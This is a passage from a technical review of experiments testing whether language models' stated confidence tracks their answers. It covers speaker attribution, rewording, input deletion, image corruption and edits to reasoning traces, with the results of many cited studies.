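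This experiment measured confidence as the probability the model gave to its first choice, rescaled to match its accuracy, so it is not stated confidence. In the second round, when the model was shown neither the first answer nor any advice, its confidence was 0.001 above the ideal. When it was shown the first answer, still without advice, its confidence was 0.210 above the ideal, even though it had received no new evidence about the city.

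The rate at which Gemma changed its answer followed the same pattern. Across all types of advice, it switched in 32.5% of cases when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. When the advice opposed its first answer, the rates were 85.0% and 39.2%. The effect disappeared when Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma that the visible answer came from another language model of similar size, with rates of 31.3% when the answer was hidden and 33.2% when it was visible.

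The model could have been copying the visible answer, so the researchers also gave it a task it could do perfectly, deciding which of two numbers was even. When they displayed the wrong number as the model's earlier answer, it changed that answer in 74.5% of cases, compared with 8.8% when its actual, correct answer was visible. The model's choice therefore still depended on whether the visible answer fit the question, at least when that was easy to check.

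Gemma also overreacted to disagreement. Let p be its initial confidence and r the adviser's accuracy. If the adviser picks the other of two options, Bayes' theorem gives the confidence that should remain:

p′ = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r]

If the model starts with confidence p = 0.8 and receives opposing advice from a source with accuracy r = 0.7, its confidence should fall to 0.63. When its first answer was hidden, the model lowered its confidence after opposing advice by an average of 2.58 times the correct amount, which here would take it down to 0.37. Its updates after supporting advice were about right, at 1.095 times the correct size. The model could be too confident in an answer it saw as its own and still lower that confidence too much when challenged.

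GPT-4o and o1-preview also changed their answers less often when their first answers were visible. The result is evidence of a real bias towards a model's own answers, but it concerns probabilities over answer options and may not fully apply to the confidence numbers a model writes.

A later experiment suggests why written confidence might be open to the same influence. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer a question, rate their confidence, and then decide whether to give the answer to a user or say "I don't know". For four models that did not reason at length before answering, stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted correctness. The median AUROC difference was 0.13 when models used a labelled scale and 0.20 when they used numbers. If stated confidence partly reflects how ready a model is to stand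 by its answer, calling the answer "your answer" could raise that confidence without changing any assessment of whether the answer is true.

### Rewording the request for confidence

In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) tested rewording on two recent models, DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. They kept each model's answers to 99 trivia questions fixed and asked for its confidence again with two equivalent requests. One was a paraphrase that used a scale from 0 to 100. The other asked for the probability that the answer was wrong, which they subtracted from 1. The table compares the results with those from the original request, which asked for the probability that the answer was true.

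| Model | New request | Mean absolute change | Changed by at least 0.2 | Crossed a threshold of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | Paraphrase | 0.084 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| DeepSeek Flash | Reversed | 0.043 | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Paraphrase | 0.053 | 6.1% | 4.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Reversed | 0.066 | 7.1% | 6.1% |

If a system accepted answers scored above 0.8 and sent the rest for checking, changing the wording would change how it handled between four and nine of the 99 answers. Some of the change in Sonnet's scores may be due to chance, because the researchers could not turn off random sampling through its interface and did not repeat the identical request as a control.

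Confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones well. DeepSeek's AUROC rose from 0.920 to 0.944 with the paraphrase, while Sonnet's fell from 0.959 to 0.927 and 0.909. These differences rest on only nine wrong answers for DeepSeek and eight for Sonnet. Sonnet's largest drop could result from a single wrong answer rising in confidence past 40% of the right ones. The high values also don't show that confidence depends on the answer, because the study has only one answer per question.

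DeepSeek's calibration depended more on when it was asked for its confidence than on either rewording. When the model gave its answer and confidence together, ECE was 0.029. When it rated the same answers in a separate call, its confidence averaged 0.776 while its accuracy was 0.909, and ECE rose to 0.133.

Other studies give a mixed picture of how much wording matters:

- *Look It Up* (2025) compared two equivalent requests on 100 questions and found correlations of 0.84 to 0.88 between the resulting scores for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet. A correlation would not reveal a shift that affected every score equally.
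- Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, found that five small open models overstated their accuracy by 60 to 78 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Changing the request from a decimal to a percentage moved four of the five by less than 10 points, so wording does not explain most of that overconfidence.
- Xu, Wen and colleagues, in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, told models to answer as an expert or a layman, or as someone of a particular race, gender or age. The stated confidence followed stereotypes about those groups.

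The scale also affects what an experimenter can detect. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) found that three values made up 78% to 92% of responses on a scale from 0 to 100 across six models. A scale from 0 to 20 separated right from wrong answers better, after adjusting for the models' accuracy. The models preferred round numbers even on scales with irregular endpoints. With so few values in use, a small change in a model's underlying probabilities can leave the written score unchanged or move it all the way to the next value in use.

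### The context behind a comparison score

Researchers often judge stated confidence against token confidence, the probability a model gives to the text of its answer. But token confidence also depends on the wording of the prompt. Kim and Kang kept each answer, its stated confidence and its correctness label fixed, and computed token confidence in different contexts. In one, the answer followed only the question and the word "Answer:". In another, it followed the full prompt that had produced it, including the request for a guess and a probability.

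Averaged over five open models and four datasets, token confidence rose from 0.149 after the bare question to 0.732 after the full prompt, and its AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702 in both comparisons, which was higher than token confidence after the bare question but lower after the full prompt. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, the measure with the higher AUROC changed, and the change was larger than statistical uncertainty could explain. Most of the change came from the instruction to give a short guess. The request for a probability had almost no effect on the ranking.

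Token confidence also depends on which answer is scored. Some evaluations use the probability of the dataset's reference answer, rather than the model's own, to predict whether the model's answer is right. With Kim and Kang's full prompt, this substitution lowered average token confidence from 0.732 to 0.273 but raised AUROC from 0.757 to 0.783. The apparent gain comes from using the answer key, which nobody has when a model is in use. A claim that stated confidence ignores the answer while token confidence does not should therefore specify the prompt and the exact answer behind each score.

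### When confidence depends on the answer and the cue

A confidence that changes with the speaker or the wording can still depend on the answer. Four invented models rating answers to the question about Australia's capital show the possibilities:

| Model | "Canberra", assistant's turn | "Canberra", user's turn | "Sydney", assistant's turn | "Sydney", user's turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on neither | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
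| Depends on the speaker | 90% | 70% | 90% | 70% |
| Depends on the answer | 90% | 90% | 20% | 20% |
| Depends on both | 90% | 70% | 40% | 20% |

The first model passes every test of stability under rewording, but its confidence is useless for choosing between the two cities. The last model fails those tests, yet its confidence in "Canberra" is 50 points higher than in "Sydney" whoever the speaker is. So Xia and colleagues' finding that stated confidence is fairly stable across equivalent prompts is no evidence that confidence depends on the answer.

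Whether the cue merely shifts the scores or also interferes with the judgement of the answer can be checked by comparing the answer gap under each version of the cue:

interaction = [C(a₁, s₁) − C(a₂, s₁)] − [C(a₁, s₂) − C(a₂, s₂)]

For the last model, the interaction is 50 − 50 = 0. Changing the speaker shifts the model's confidence but does not change the difference between the answers. An experimenter could correct this shift by recalibrating separately for each prompt. If the interaction is not zero, shifting the scores alone cannot restore the lost difference.

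Changing the speaker moved percentage confidence by 0.181 in Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' experiment, while Kim and Kang found an average confidence gap of only 0.056 between right and plausible wrong answers. The models and questions differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that changing the speaker can affect confidence more than replacing a right answer with a plausible wrong one. If so, comparing confidence scores from prompts that attribute answers to different speakers would be misleading.

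Some evidence also suggests that changing the speaker does more than shift the scores. In most of Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' data, the confidence scores for correct and incorrect answers overlapped heavily in both versions. But for one cluster of incorrect answers, confidence was close to zero when the answer appeared in the user's turn and rose to as much as 60% when it appeared in the assistant's. Swapping answers only in the assistant's turn could therefore miss much of the models' ability to reject those answers.

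## Deleting or corrupting parts of the input

In input ablation, the experimenter removes part of the prompt, such as the answer, the question or a supporting document, and asks for the confidence again. Removing the answer differs from swapping it, because a swap always leaves the model with some answer to rate. If a model states 95% confidence both with "Canberra" in the prompt and with a blank in its place, it did not need the word to produce that number.

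### What each deletion predicts

Deleting part of the input should sometimes raise a model's confidence. The model that answers "Canberra" in 18 of 20 attempts and "Sydney" in the other two has a 90% chance of success on the question. If the experimenter hides the answer and the model still treats the question as answered, 90% is the best estimate of the chance that the hidden answer is correct. Hiding "Canberra" should lower confidence from about 100% to 90%, and hiding "Sydney" should raise it from about 0% to 90%. Average confidence over all 20 attempts is 90% before and after the answers are hidden.

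Masking the answer can therefore leave average confidence unchanged both for a model that judges answers perfectly and for one that uses only the question. It narrows the spread of the first model's scores but doesn't change the second model's scores. A model could also treat the blank as a failure to answer, in which case its confidence should be close to zero.

| Part removed | If the confidence depends on that part | If it does not |
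|---|---|---|
| Answer | Scores for different answers to a question converge, on the chance of success or near zero | No change |
| Question | Confidence drops, because nothing shows whether the answer fits | No change |
| Supporting evidence | Confidence falls if the evidence favoured the answer and rises if it counted against it | No change |

### Masking the answer

Seo and colleagues replaced the answer with an equal number of padding tokens, the filler that software adds to bring texts to the same length. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on TriviaQA and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 on LogiQA. Both models' confidence scores remained heavily skewed towards high values with the answer removed.

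Llama answered about 75% of the trivia questions correctly, so fairly high confidence without an answer would be reasonable. But Mistral's accuracy on LogiQA cannot have been above 44%, because its average confidence with its answers in view was about 51 percentage points higher than its accuracy, and the highest possible average on the two scales was 95%. High confidence is therefore wrong whether Mistral treated the padding as a hidden answer or as no answer. Padding does not force a high score, since the same masking lowered confidence after Seo and colleagues retrained the models.

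These models may still use an answer when they have one. Kim and Kang's similarly sized models gave low confidence to answers unrelated to the question. A model might write a high number by default and lower it only when something looks clearly wrong, and a row of padding may not cause it to lower the number.

Seo and colleagues masked only the answer. The opposite test would blank the question and leave "Canberra" in place. Nobody can tell whether "Canberra" is correct without knowing the question, so high confidence would have to come from the request's wording or the familiarity of the answer.

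### Attribution scores

Seo and colleagues also estimated how much each part of the prompt contributes to the confidence without changing the prompt. Their first method, attention rollout, uses attention weights, which set how much each token draws on the tokens before it in a given layer of the network. For layer i, with attention matrix Wᵢ, the method computes

Aᵢ = 0.5 Wᵢ + 0.5 I

where the identity matrix I stands for the information that passes through the layer unchanged. Multiplying these matrices from the first layer to the last gives an estimate of how much each early token feeds into each late one. In Gemma-2-9b-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average score from the confidence to the answer was significantly lower than from the confidence to the question or from the answer to the question.

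The order of the text could account for some of this gap. A simple example is a prompt of three tokens, a question, an answer and a confidence score, in which every token attends equally to itself and everything before it. After one layer, the confidence token's rollout score is 0.17 for both the question and the answer. After two layers, it is 0.32 for the question and 0.24 for the answer. After 32 layers, the number in Llama-3.1-8B, it is more than 0.99 for the question and less than 0.001 for the answer. This happens because the answer token also attends to the question, so rollout moves part of the answer's score to the question at every layer. Real attention is not uniform, so this calculation does not explain the measured gap, but it shows that a low score for the answer is weak evidence that the model makes little use of it.

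The second method, integrated gradients, compares the actual input x with a baseline x′, for which Seo and colleagues used a vector of zeros. It moves from the baseline to the input in small steps and adds up how strongly the output F responds to each input feature along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

In one example with Gemma, the ten tokens with the largest scores were formatting markers, labels and instruction words such as "Provide" and "only". The answer token, "Exile", was not among them.

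Both methods give weaker evidence than an intervention. Attention weights describe where a token draws information from, but rollout leaves out most of what the network does with that information. Integrated gradients explain why the output differs from the output for a vector of zeros. Instruction words matter a great deal in that comparison, because without them nothing would prompt the model to write a confidence score. Testing answer dependence means comparing the scores for "Canberra" and "Sydney" instead, and a token with a small attribution could still account for the difference between them.

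### Corrupted and missing images

When a model accepts images, an experimenter can degrade the input in steps, which is a gentler form of ablation. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, gave Qwen2-VL-2B-Instruct 100 photographs of food, each with four possible labels, and applied six kinds of damage, including blur, glare, compression and low light, at three strengths. Average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 conditions, including the undamaged one. In the darkest images, accuracy fell from 0.99 to 0.22, slightly below chance, while stated confidence fell by 0.029.

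The model gave a stock answer of 0.90 in almost every case. Ferdous notes that his prompt, which contained worked examples, may have encouraged this. He chose the prompt after a trial on only five items. The second model in the study, SmolVLM-Instruct, gave a usable number in just one of five attempts with its best prompt.

Larger models have shown related problems. *Know What You do Not Know* (2025) tested GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus on images with three types of corruption at five strengths. Ferdous reports that calibration error rose with the strength of the corruption and that the models stayed overconfident throughout. They also sometimes refused to answer when images were badly distorted. Refusing is sensible when evidence is missing, but a refusal yields no confidence score, so an average over the remaining answers can hide it. *MedQ-Deg* (2026) found that overconfidence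 grew in every model it tested as medical images got worse. Overconfidence can grow even while confidence falls, if accuracy falls further, so this result does not show that confidence stayed flat.

Flat confidence could also mean that the model did not detect the damage. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, checked for this in six open models by blurring the part of the image that the question was about. On 83 images where the blur had barely affected one model's output, a simple classifier using features from each model's own image encoder could tell blurred images from clean ones with an accuracy of 0.72 to 0.79. The encoders had therefore picked up the blur, but the most likely next token changed in only 2% to 11% of cases. Zhang measured next-token probabilities, not stated confidence, but the same check would make flat stated confidence easier to interpret.

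In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images, such as which type of fracture is visible in an X-ray, and gave them to models without any images. More than 60% of the time on average, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and their variants described visual details without expressing doubt. With the extra instructions common in benchmark tests, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time. Asadi and colleagues recorded whether the text expressed uncertainty but did not ask for numerical confidence, which might have behaved differently.

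High confidence without the image can be justified, because the model may be able to get the information it needs elsewhere. GPT-5.1 correctly answered 829 of the 1,730 questions (48%) in MMMU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge with images, without seeing any of the images. It answered 76% correctly when it had them.

### Removed and replaced evidence

The same difficulty affects a test on a more recent model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. *Identity or Evidence?* (Brilli and Georgila, 2026) gave the model 286 pairs of a gene and a disease and asked whether a drug programme that had completed phase II trials went any further. Each prompt included a dossier of mostly genetic evidence. The researchers then removed the dossier, hid the names, or gave a false identity.

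| Condition | Accuracy | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Names and dossier | 0.783 | 0.725 |
| Names only | 0.836 | 0.722 |
| Dossier only | 0.531 | 0.639 |
| False identity | 0.202 | 0.711 |

Removing the dossier left confidence almost unchanged. Accuracy rose slightly, so there was no reason for confidence to fall, and the result doesn't show that confidence ignores the evidence. The dossier contained little useful information, and the model seems to have known many of the outcomes already. When Brilli and Georgila asked it to recall the recorded outcome without a dossier, it was right on 83.6% of the 238 pairs it answered.

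The other two conditions are more informative about confidence. Hiding the names lowered accuracy by 0.252 but confidence by only 0.086, so confidence fell far less than it should have. With a false identity, the model was wrong four times out of five but almost as confident as before.

Brilli and Georgila also checked whether the model would react to strong evidence at all. When they added an artificial line that agreed with the true outcome 95% of the time, accuracy rose to 0.962. Accuracy was 0.479 when the line's value was unrelated to the outcome. The model followed the line in at least 99% of cases in both conditions, with similar stated confidence. This control shows that the prompt format can convey evidence, though following one explicit line is much easier than weighing a whole dossier.

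A fairer deletion test would remove evidence that the model demonstrably needs. Brilli and Georgila removed such evidence from 96 questions about scientific papers by blacking out the supporting passage in steps. With the names still visible, accuracy fell from 0.990 with the full passage to 0.865 with two-thirds of the words gone and 0.531 with all of them gone. Confidence grounded in the evidence should fall too, but they report confidence figures only for the clinical task.

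*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) removed news articles one at a time from the prompts of EF-8B, a model that states the probability of future events. It averaged the stated probability over three runs per prompt so that random variation would not be mistaken for an effect of the missing article. Across 1,303 removals, the change in probability was only weakly related to the change in the model's written reasoning (rank correlation 0.215). Removing an article could therefore change the probability without a matching change in the reasoning, or the reverse.

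### The objection from unnatural inputs

A prompt with a row of padding where the answer should be is unlike anything in the model's training data. The model's confidence might drop because the prompt is strange rather than because evidence is missing. The strange prompt could also explain unchanged confidence, since a model that cannot interpret it may give a default number.

Adding filler to a prompt can lower a model's performance even when no information is removed. *Masks Can Be Distracting* (2025) studied diffusion language models, which write by filling in mask tokens. Appending extra mask tokens to the prompt lowered the performance of two versions of LLaDA by up to 23 and 27 percentage points. Appending rows of dots lowered it by at most 3 and 10 points. In another model, Dream, masks and dots had similar effects.

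A change of format can also damage calibration. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) replaced images with text descriptions that kept most of their content, and ECE rose from 0.088 to 0.254. Generating a new image from the description partly restored calibration. The new image could not hold more information about the original than the description did, so lost information cannot explain the whole rise.

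Experimenters can choose among several ways to blank an input:

- **Padding** keeps the length of the prompt and the position of every other token. But software usually hides padding from a model during training, so the model has had little practice reading it. It may not be neutral either. In Qwen models the padding token is also the end-of-text marker, as *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) notes, and such markers can attract attention whatever the surrounding text.
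- **Average embeddings** replace the vectors that represent the answer with their average over many prompts. The result is closer to a typical input than a vector of zeros, but the average of "Canberra", "Sydney" and "photosynthesis" need not resemble any word. It can also leak information. If only one prompt in the dataset is long enough to reach a given position, the average there is that prompt's own value, a problem that *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) points out.
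- **Blocked attention** leaves the text in place but prevents later tokens from reading it. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, chose this method for hiding a model's reasoning because deleting the text would shift the position of everything after it.
- **Plausible replacements** put a different but natural text in the gap, such as another answer or a passage that supports one.

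How words are removed affects the results. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) removed the same words from texts in several ways and measured how well classifiers performed. Replacing words with zero vectors was up to 10.45 points worse than replacing them with mask tokens for BERT, and cutting words out was up to 4.72 points worse than blocking attention to them for RoBERTa. Both are older models trained to fill in mask tokens, and most of today's chat models have no equivalent token. The study recommends training models on inputs with words blanked out, so that such inputs are no longer unusual for them. But this changes the model, so the results may not apply to the original model's confidence.

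Replacements avoid the strangeness best, provided they are plausible. For *RAG-Stress* (2026), six annotators checked 1,000 passages edited to support a wrong answer. They judged that 88.1% read fluently, kept the original relation, supported the new answer and did not give away the correct one. But a replacement adds evidence as well as removing it. A passage naming Sydney as Australia's capital should push confidence in "Canberra" below its level with no passage. To measure the effect of missing evidence, an experimenter therefore also needs a natural passage that is irrelevant to the question.

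Testers can also tell the model what is missing. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1's accuracy fell in most categories when they told it there was no image and asked it to guess. The image was missing in both cases, so the model's behaviour depended on whether it had been told. A silent deletion tests both whether the model notices the gap and whether its confidence depends on the missing part.

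### The limits of partial inputs

Researchers also train a new model on only one part of each example to see what it can predict. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, examined this practice on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the first sentence may imply the second, contradict it or do neither. If a model that sees only the second sentence can't predict the relationship, researchers tend to conclude that the dataset has no easy shortcuts.

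Feng and colleagues built a counterexample by hiding a code word in each sentence. The pair A and B meant that the first sentence implied the second, A and F meant a contradiction, and A and D meant neither. Each code word appeared equally often with all three labels, so neither sentence alone predicted the label, but a model given both could get every label right without understanding either sentence. They found a milder version of this problem in the real data. A classifier given only the second sentence was right 70.1% of the time. Adding the last noun of the first sentence raised this to 74.6%, which solved 15% of the examples that had seemed to require real understanding.

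Success with a partial input proves that a cue exists, but not that the model under study uses it. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) therefore recommends editing one cue, keeping the rest of the example the same, and checking whether the model's output changes.

Deleting the question or the answer can show that a model's confidence depends on both, but not that the model checks whether the answer is true. Suppose a model states 90% confidence when the answer repeats a word from the question and 30% when it does not. In a balanced set of questions and answers, neither the question alone nor the answer alone would predict its confidence. Blanking either one would remove the repetition and lower the confidence from 90% to 30%, as one might expect from a model that checks whether the answer is true. To expose the shortcut, an experimenter would have to compare right and wrong answers that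 repeat the same words.

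## Altering the written reasoning before the confidence is given

Reasoning models write a long reasoning trace before they answer, so the text that precedes their stated confidence includes the question, the trace and the answer. The trace can change which answer the model gives. It can also change the model's confidence in an answer that stays the same. If r₁ and r₂ are two traces that lead to the same answer, confidence depends on the trace itself when

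P(C | q, r₁, a) ≠ P(C | q, r₂, a)

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues introduced tests of whether a model's answer depends on its trace, including cutting the trace short and adding mistakes to it. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) uses these two tests along with two others, paraphrasing the trace and replacing it with filler. Similar edits can test confidence:

| Change | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
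| Cut the trace short | Whether confidence changes as the reasoning accumulates |
| Remove hedges or rejected alternatives | Whether tone affects confidence separately from content |
| Insert an error | Whether confidence falls when the reasoning is wrong |
| Swap in another trace for the same question | Whether confidence depends on the particular trace |
| Keep the trace and change the text around it | Whether anything besides the trace affects confidence |
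| Show the trace to a second model | Whether the trace contains the information behind the confidence |

### Cutting the trace short

In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) cut reasoning traces at every tenth of their length, made the model answer at once, and recorded its answer and stated confidence. They used the trivia question sets TriviaQA and NonambigQA because stopping early barely affects accuracy on them. In reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters, calibration and discrimination mostly improved steadily as more of the trace became available. Ordinary models from the same families showed no consistent improvement, and some got worse.

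In one example, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B answered "Cleisthenes" wherever its reasoning trace stopped. Its confidence rose after the trace mentioned that Cleisthenes had also created the Council of 500, fell when Pericles came up as a possible answer, and rose again when Pericles was ruled out. The question and answer stayed the same, so the changes in confidence came from the trace.

Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, controlled how much the model reasoned. They tested DeepSeek-R1-32B on 270 questions, adding "Wait," whenever it was about to stop too soon and cutting it off at a fixed number of tokens. Without reasoning, its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56. With 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning, AUROC rose to 0.80 and accuracy rose from 41% to 63%. On factual questions, 200 tokens raised AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84 but accuracy only from 51% to 53%, so better answers are unlikely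 to explain the gain in AUROC.

Yoon and colleagues extended finished reasoning traces by adding "Wait," but calibration did not reliably improve. This result is compatible with Podolak and Verma's, because much of their gain came from the first few hundred tokens, which a finished trace usually already contains.

### Content and tone

Truncating a trace removes facts, rejected alternatives and hedges such as "maybe" together, so it can't show which of these matters. Yoon and colleagues therefore edited R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's finished traces in three ways. In one version, they cut the closing passage in which the model assessed its own confidence. In another, GPT-4.1 removed or rephrased the hedges but kept the rest as close to the original as possible. In the third, GPT-4.1 kept only the parts that directly supported the final answer.

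| Trace | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | NonambigQA ECE | NonambigQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| No passage about confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| No hedges | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| No alternatives or backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| No trace | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

Accuracy was almost the same for all four versions with a trace. Removing the alternatives made calibration about as poor as having no trace, though AUROC remained higher. This is expected if the stated confidence depends on the trace's content, because a trace with only supporting evidence makes the answer look better supported. But the edit also shortened the trace. Replacing the deleted passages with irrelevant text of the same length would separate the effect of content from the effect of length.

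Removing the hedges, which mainly changed the tone of the reasoning, made the model overconfident but better at ranking right answers above wrong ones, as measured by AUROC. On TriviaQA, it gave almost every answer a confidence of either 95% or 65%, and Yoon and colleagues attribute the higher AUROC to this narrower choice. That explanation is incomplete, because merging confidence levels can raise AUROC only if the finer distinctions were ranking answers worse than chance. GPT-4.1, which made the edits, could probably have answered many of the questions itself, and it may have left more doubt in the traces that led to wrong answers. Yoon and colleagues checked 100 examples of each edit by hand and found that over 90% met their requirements, but a subtle difference of this kind would be hard to spot.

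*Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) looked for phrases that predict confidence in seven open models. It mainly measured confidence as the probability of the chosen option after the trace, not as a written number. Doubtful-sounding words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" predicted higher confidence, while phrases about checking for mistakes predicted lower confidence.

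To test whether the phrases caused the difference, Ozaki and colleagues told the models either to avoid the five strongest confidence-raising phrases or to use them. Avoiding them lowered ECE in six of the seven models, but using them also lowered it in five. If the phrases caused overconfidence, using them should have made calibration worse. The models also wrote new traces in both conditions, so the content changed along with the phrases. When Phi-4 mini avoided the phrases, its ECE fell from 0.285 to 0.128 and its accuracy from 0.660 to 0.654. When it used them, ECE fell to 0.132 and accuracy to 0.245. These results are weak evidence that particular phrases raise confidence.

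Repeating an answer in a trace can also affect confidence without adding evidence. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) reports that when vision-language models mentioned an answer more often in their traces, they tended to give it a higher final probability, even if it was wrong. When the models reasoned and answered again with their earlier reasoning and answers still in context, that probability approached 100% after a single round, with no gain in accuracy. These results also concern answer probabilities, and stated confidence may behave differently.

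### Inserting an error

An inserted error does not always lead to a wrong answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) gives an example in which someone has five apples and buys three more, and the experimenter changes "5 + 3 = 8" in the written reasoning to "5 + 7 = 12". The model may ignore the change and continue with 8, notice the mistake and correct it, or continue with 12. High confidence is justified in the first two cases because the answer is right. An experimenter who averages over all three could mistake successful recovery for insensitivity to errors.

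Holding the answer fixed avoids this problem and separates two kinds of grounded report. Suppose the experimenter edits the trace to end in 12 but keeps 8 as the final answer. A model that checks the answer against the question should remain confident, while one that relies on the trace should become less confident. If the experimenter also changes the answer to 12, the first model should lose confidence, but the second may not.

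The size and position of the error also matter. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) changes the numbers in a step by at most 3, which leaves the step's length, wording and logic almost intact. This is a good way to alter a trace's content without altering its tone. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) corrupts one step and deletes everything after it, so that later steps can't reveal the original result. It uses only problems the model had answered correctly, which is reasonable for studying answers, but a test of confidence also needs problems the model got wrong.

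Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, inserted errors into arithmetic problems with two to four steps by changing the model's earlier result, for example by adding 1 or multiplying by 10. They tested four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, one of them both with and without extended reasoning. When they asked for confidence in a fixed format, the scores took only two values, and the error rates at those values were indistinguishable. A probe on the models' activations distinguished corrupted problems from clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98, but the same probe was near chance at predicting whether the error would make the final answer wrong.

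Stated confidence therefore did not indicate whether these models had recovered from the error. But Goel and colleagues asked the models for confidence only after a corrupted step, so we cannot tell from their results how much the error changed that confidence. Measuring the change would require also asking for confidence after the clean version of each problem.

*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) asked models for their confidence after each step and checked whether it dropped at the first error. It concludes that models fail to detect errors as they make them. The models did not express doubt when they made a mistake, but when the researchers inserted expressions of uncertainty into the models' written reasoning, the models reliably went on to repair their work.

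### The same trace in a different context

In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) changed the text before the problem rather than the trace. They removed the last 64 tokens from each of Qwen3-32B's traces for MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. They then inserted a request for the model to rate its confidence in its partial solution, using ten categories from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

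The context was the problem alone, the problem after 128 or about 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays, or the problem after an unrelated exchange with a user. The model had originally written the traces in the same kinds of context. The table shows the share of traces rated "Almost certain", the highest category.

| Context in which the model wrote the trace | Problem alone | 128 tokens of Shakespeare | 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare | Earlier exchange |
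|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem alone | 62.0% | 68.0% | 90.4% | 78.4% |
| Shakespeare | 41.2% | 48.2% | 85.4% | 64.4% |
| Earlier exchange | 46.8% | 55.5% | 86.7% | 70.5% |

Each row uses the same traces throughout, so the differences within it come from the context. The Shakespeare text is not evidence that an algebra solution is correct, yet it raised confidence in every row. The effect also appeared when Rodionov and colleagues kept only the first half of each trace. In that test, 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare raised the share in the highest category from 38.0% to 57.8% for traces written with the problem alone.

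These percentages make the change look larger than it is. The model usually chose between the top two categories, which cover 80% to 90% and 90% to 100%. If all traces outside the top category in the first row fell in the second-highest, and each category is counted as its midpoint, average confidence rose from 91.2% to 94.0%. With scores from 0 to 99, the model mostly chose between 98 and 99, and the share of 99s rose from 85.9% to 90.4%. The shift is systematic, but a user would hardly notice it in a single report.

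The change in context accompanied a larger change in behaviour. When the model continued the shortened traces for another 64 tokens, it finished reasoning in 21% of cases with the problem alone and in 46% with 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare. The share of continuations containing "wait" fell from 11% to 5%. These figures cover traces originally written in the other contexts.

Comparing the columns shows the effect of replacing one trace with another for the same problem. When the model saw only the problem, replacing its usual traces with those written after Shakespeare lowered the share in the highest confidence category by 20.8 percentage points. When it also saw 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare, the same replacement lowered the share by only 5.0 points. The irrelevant text may have made confidence less sensitive to the trace, but a share already near 90% also has less room to vary. The replacement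 traces did not always have to lead to the same answer as the originals, so part of the difference may come from the answers.

### Giving the trace to a second reader

If a trace contains everything behind a model's confidence, another model should be able to estimate that confidence from the trace alone. Podolak and Verma tested this with GPT-4o-mini. It first listed the candidate answers in DeepSeek's trace, then gave a probability to each as the answer DeepSeek would choose. The entropy of those probabilities was the reader's measure of uncertainty:

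H = −Σᵢ p(i) log p(i)

If the reader expects "Cambridge" with 90% probability and "London" with 10%, the entropy is 0.47 bits. At 50% each, it is 1 bit.

With traces of about 3,400 tokens, the reader's entropy had an AUROC of 0.841 for detecting DeepSeek's wrong answers, compared with 0.851 for DeepSeek's own stated confidence. Podolak and Verma conclude that almost all of the confidence signal can be read from the trace. They also argue that the model has no hidden estimate of its confidence, and that its stated confidence may just summarize the alternatives written in the trace.

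The two scores had nearly equal AUROC values, but their rank correlation was 0.57, so the reader often ordered the questions differently from DeepSeek. Ties among DeepSeek's rounded percentages may have lowered the correlation. The similar AUROC values show that the trace contains a signal about as useful as DeepSeek's confidence, but they don't show that the reader recovered that confidence.

Several details of the test also helped the reader:

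- DeepSeek's instructions told it to keep reassessing its confidence while reasoning. In one trace about the Fitzwilliam Museum, it wrote that its confidence was high. The reader could pick up such remarks without weighing the alternatives.
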